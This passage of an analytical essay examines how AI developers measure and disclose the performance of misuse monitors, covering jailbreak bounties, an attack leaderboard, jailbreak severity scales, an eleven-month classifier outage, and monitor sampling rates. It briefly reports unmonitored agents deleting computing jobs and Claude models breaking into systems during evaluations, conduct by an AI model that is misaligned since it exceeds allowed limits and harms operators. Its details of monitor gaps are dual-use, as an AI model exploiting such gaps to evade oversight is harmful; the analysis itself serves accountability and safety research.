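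Rewards and contract terms also influence who takes part. Anthropic's bounty on the final system paid up to $35,000, depending on the number of questions answered. OpenAI's biology bounties offered $25,000, later $50,000, for the first complete success. A scaled reward gives people a reason to report partial results, while a single large prize suits those who are confident of winning.

Both companies' bounties for biological and chemical weapons require non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these agreements may drive capable researchers away. Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets anyone submit without such an agreement and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but it pays nothing. A programme that fails to attract skilled attackers will receive few jailbreak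 reports, even if the monitor is weak.

### The same attacks on four developers' models

FAR.AI avoided many of these problems by running the same set of attacks against every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts, and tested them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the estimated cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

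| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

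FAR.AI's headline of a "hundredfold" difference in cost is less certain. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attacks suggests a true success rate below about 0.3%, at least 21 times lower than Grok's and 6 times lower than Gemini's. The rest of the difference comes from other parts of the cost estimate. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

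A score of zero means that a model withstands fixed combinations of common attack techniques, which FAR.AI intended as a minimum standard. The test can't rank the two stronger models, and it doesn't show that either is secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and they found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

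The results also reflect each model's whole set of safeguards, including its refusal training. Google has not said which products use its probes, so the Gemini result is weak evidence about the probes themselves. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors on activations and independent filters on prompts and answers, because these can catch attacks that get past the model's refusals.

A robustness score is also incomplete without a measure of false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares each system's responses to ordinary prompts with its responses to the same prompts altered by a known jailbreak technique. According to the benchmark's documentation, a developer could improve its result by training a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the underlying request is harmless.

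### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that unlocks one borderline answer and a method that unlocks nearly everything. In July 2026, after the dispute over Amazon's findings on Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

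Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

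If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the provisional level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

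The rating depends on the date as well as the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

On September 1, OpenAI said that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of such a system in November, and this is probably the result of that work, since Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the Forum's members. The Forum's four criteria closely match Anthropic's, but each runs from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains:

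| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can launch an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

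The first two scores measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and all four combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the system before then.

A common scale would let developers report how many jailbreaks of each severity their testers found, which would be more informative than reporting "no universal jailbreak". But people can agree on the criteria and still disagree about a score. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, which would imply a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0. The US government considered the same finding serious enough for export controls, and later in June the think tank CNAS (2026) said its severity was still contested.

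Because this scale measures capability gain against existing models, jailbreaks of one company's models become less severe on it when another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, since attackers can already get the same help there. This is a sensible way to measure the extra danger from a particular jailbreak, but a poor way to track a monitor's quality over time, because the ratings can fall without any improvement in the monitor.

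Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* uses CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, as a warning for jailbreak scoring. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although research found that this worked no better than choosing flaws at random. The scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what an affected system can reach. For example, a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent with access to critical systems. This objection is strongest for companies that deploy agents and weaker for misuse of a public model, where attackers choose their own tools and targets.

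Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale that rates their products, and would prefer to develop it through an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI, so the recommendation is not neutral. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* likewise describes the July draft as one company's attempt to set rules for everyone. Moving the work to the Forum reduces Anthropic's control, but the companies being rated still write the criteria.

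Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft but are more concerned about who assigns the scores. Developers currently grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to their bounties, often against criteria the outsiders cannot see, and have a reason to understate the severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and writes that developers dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings. He and Barton-Cooper propose an independent organisation to grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on severity and repair times. They also want similar ratings for other catastrophic risks, since Anthropic's draft and the Forum's system cover only cyber misuse. Much of the red-teaming in the comparison table concerned biological and chemical weapons.

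## What the public disclosures leave out

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published much more about how their monitors perform in tests than about how they perform on live traffic. The share of real misuse that a monitor misses is very hard to measure, but developers could get most of the other missing figures by counting. Publishing totals and averages would help attackers very little, but naming an unmonitored product or describing an unrepaired jailbreak in detail could help them a lot. Developers can also be unaware of gaps in their own monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used.

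| Missing figure | Nearest published information |
|---|---|
| Share of real misuse that monitors miss | OpenAI's recall on difficult test cases for GPT-5.6: 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity |
| False alarms by user group | Astra's refusal of 4.7% of SecureBio's benign biology requests |
| Thresholds | The weights in Anthropic's combined score, without the cut-off |
| Added delay | OpenAI's description of when an answer pauses, without a duration |
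| Absolute compute cost | Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% of the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4 |
| Coverage by product and cloud service | OpenAI's list of interfaces for Astra's agent monitor |
| Flags that people review, and what follows | About 50 runs a week by Anthropic's own internal agents |
| Successful attacks after launch | Anthropic's statements that it knew of no public universal jailbreak |
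| Time that monitors spend switched off | Anthropic's account of the eleven-month gap |

Google gives none of these figures for the probes it runs on Gemini.

### Why misses are so hard to count

A monitor doesn't flag the harmful exchanges it misses, so someone has to find them among the traffic it let through. Reading a random sample does not work when harm is rare. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those, about one exchange in 10 million is a missed harmful one. Reviewers would have to read about 30 million exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding one.

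A second monitor can search far more traffic than people can. If the two monitors make independent errors, the overlap between them gives an estimate of the total number of attacks:

N ≈ A × B / C

Here A and B are the numbers of real attacks that each monitor catches, and C is the number that both catch. Suppose the live monitor catches 80 attacks, the second catches 60, and both catch 48 of the same attacks. The live monitor caught 48 of the second monitor's 60, or 80%, so its 80 catches are probably about 80% of the total. That would mean there were about 100 attacks and it missed about 20. In practice, both monitors are likely to miss the best-disguised requests, so the estimate would be too low. It would still be more informative about live performance than a test set. A developer can't run this kind of search afterwards for customers whose agreements rule out stored conversations.

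Reports on misuse do not show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, which could be nearly all the misuse or only a small part.

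### Figures that developers could count

False alarms by profession are much easier to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet biologists and security specialists for special access, so they know some users' professions. They could run the standard monitors on these users' traffic without acting on the flags, and publish the share of exchanges flagged. Very few vetted users are attackers, so nearly all the flags would be on legitimate work. The result would show how much the default settings interfere with specialists' work, but it would not apply to students or clinicians, who ask easier questions.

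Anthropic's August update on Fable 5 gave only a relative figure, an 85% drop in biology fallbacks. That could mean the share of a group's biology questions being diverted fell from 40% under the old classifier to 6% under the new one, or from 10% to 1.5%. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends a higher standard to developers. It advises them to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, report the statistical uncertainty, and document the test well enough for others to repeat it.

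Delay is also easy to measure, and developers have little reason to keep it secret because users can time a pause themselves. OpenAI does not say how often Astra's answers pause or for how long. An average alone would be misleading, because if 1% of answers paused for three seconds, the average delay would be only 0.03 seconds.

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold absolute compute costs. If a developer revealed that monitoring cost $1 per million tokens and added 1% to the cost of running the model, rivals could work out that the model cost $100 per million tokens. A percentage alone reveals much less, so OpenAI could give one instead of describing the cost of the Astra agent monitor as "significant". This would help other developers decide whether they could afford a similar monitor.

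The developers also don't say how many misuse flags people review. OpenAI doesn't give the number of manual reviews, account bans or successful appeals for Astra. Anthropic publishes comparable counts for another kind of harm. Its Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearinghouse NCMEC in the first half of 2026. A classifier for previously unknown material accounted for 2,018 of them.

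A similar table for biology and cybersecurity would not show attackers how to avoid a flag, but it could reveal how few cases staff have time to read. That might encourage someone who expected only automated checks. Publishing rounded totals every six months would reduce that risk.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Published error rates all apply only when the monitor is running. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with Claude and rate its answers, the biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no recorded flags to review.

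Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring, but Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it acknowledges that many of the outside vendors who hired the contractors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. It concluded that other, undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely, and raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

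The effect of a gap on a monitor's recall is simple to calculate:

effective recall = share of harmful requests that the monitor checks × recall on those requests

A monitor that checks 98% of harmful requests and catches 95% of those it checks has an effective recall of about 93%. But attackers can choose how they reach a model. If half of all harmful requests came through an unmonitored route, effective recall would be 47.5%, even if that route carried very little ordinary traffic.

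In a second incident involving the same group of workers, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

Developers could report how many hours each monitor was off and what share of traffic it missed, much as cloud companies report outages. Such reports would not have revealed the contractor gap at the time, because Anthropic did not know about it. To find such gaps, a developer could regularly send harmless test requests through every product and cloud service and check that each one triggers the expected flag.

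### What secrecy protects

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) says it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The misuse reason is stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

Developers have a reasonable case for withholding exact thresholds. A threshold of 0.7 means little to the public, who cannot see the monitor's scores and could not compare them with another monitor's. But it could be useful to an attacker who had obtained a copy of the classifier.

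Publishing an aggregate error rate is less risky than publishing a detailed breakdown, which could point to the subjects that a monitor handles worst. If an attacker learns that a monitor catches 80% of the cases in a private test set, they still don't know which 20% it misses. They might choose the developer with the lowest recall, but FAR.AI's public leaderboard already shows large differences between companies. OpenAI has published recall figures for several monitors, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable.

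Timing matters most when disclosing coverage gaps and jailbreaks, because publishing a working method before the fix directly helps attackers. After the fix, a developer could publish the number and severity of successful attacks and the time each fix took, without explaining how the attacks worked. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

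Companies can also redact too much. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report with internal documents, and published the resulting review. The review criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was unusually informative about the model's alignment, and suggested publishing an account of it without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not include such an account in the published report. Claude Mythos 5 had access to material that outside readers did not, though as Anthropic's own model it is not an independent reviewer.

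It is harder for developers to justify hiding a monitor's existence than hiding its settings, as Anthropic accepted when it reversed Fable 5's unannounced safeguard.

### What reviewers with access have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's unpublished evidence than most outsiders. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. The review found Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence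 suggested.

This review concerned harmful behaviour by the models themselves, mainly when Anthropic uses them internally. It did not assess the classifiers that detect users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it provides no evidence about their error rates. It does show that a monitoring system can look better in public documents than it does to someone who has read the private ones.

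Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear under those terms. But if a reviewer working under the same terms published nothing, it would be hard to tell why, since a company with a veto can block an unfavourable review.

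Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that some of the company's internal monitoring covers only a small share of traffic. An appendix describes the monitoring, and a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the sampling rates. One monitor checks every answer from common agent tools in which the model uses extended thinking. Another checks 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At the 0.2% rate, if an agent misbehaved in 100 exchanges and sampling were random, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one of them.

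According to the same post, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system, and Anthropic found out only because of the damage. In February and March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the internal monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has repaired.

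By November, METR had better terms for reviewing a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions still limited what METR could say about the size of the speed-up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

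Similar terms would work well for misuse monitors. A reviewer could run a secret test set, examine a sample of flags, and publish error rates with a statement about any redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports. The trust had not requested one for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

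Without such access, outsiders have to accept some important claims on trust. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic said its production safeguards would have prevented this. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test that claim while it withheld the logs. The objection is fair, but Anthropic could address it without publishing the logs in full. A trusted reviewer could replay them with the safeguards on and report how many of the actions the safeguards blocked.

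### Other developers and open-weight models

Outsiders know much less about the monitors that xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers run on the models they host. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures. Anthropic looks worse than its competitors in some respects only because it has disclosed more. The lack of reported outages at other companies is not evidence that their monitors were always on.

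METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Meta took part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The assessment examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies, so it did not test how Meta screens requests from the public.

Attack tests provide only indirect evidence about monitors. FAR.AI's poor result for Grok 4.5, for example, doesn't show whether the model had a monitor that failed, a monitor for other subjects, or no monitor. To interpret such a result, outsiders need at least a list of each product's monitors and the harms they cover.

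Even a full description of a developer's monitors would have limited value for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An external classifier stays on the developer's servers, and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out or switch off a probe. The developer also cannot ban these users' accounts, retain their conversations or update the safeguards on their computers.

Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so the monitors on their own chat services and APIs cover only part of the models' use. Other companies that host the models can add monitors, but an attacker can choose a host without them or rent computers and run the model privately. The released models keep their refusal training, but people can remove much of it by training the model further. Open weights also limit what a strong monitor on a closed model can achieve, because an attacker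 it stops may be able to switch to an open model with similar abilities.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says they can include all of this in a system card. They must also publish a safety framework, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. A developer can meet these duties without giving a monitor's false negative rate, flag rate or hours of operation.

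The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Developers have 15 days to report them to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Anthropic's contractor gap probably would not have qualified, because the company found no resulting harm.

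Lawmakers chose some of these limits deliberately. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed certain types of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. The state receives summaries but keeps them confidential.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents to the state. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and the measures against them. They only have to publish a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

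Much of what the public knows about failed monitors therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. thezvi considers Anthropic's August report moderately good news, assuming the company did not leave out the worst incidents. Anthropic is now setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, and promises clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it extended those criteria to misuse monitors, readers could tell whether a report that listed no outages meant none had occurred.
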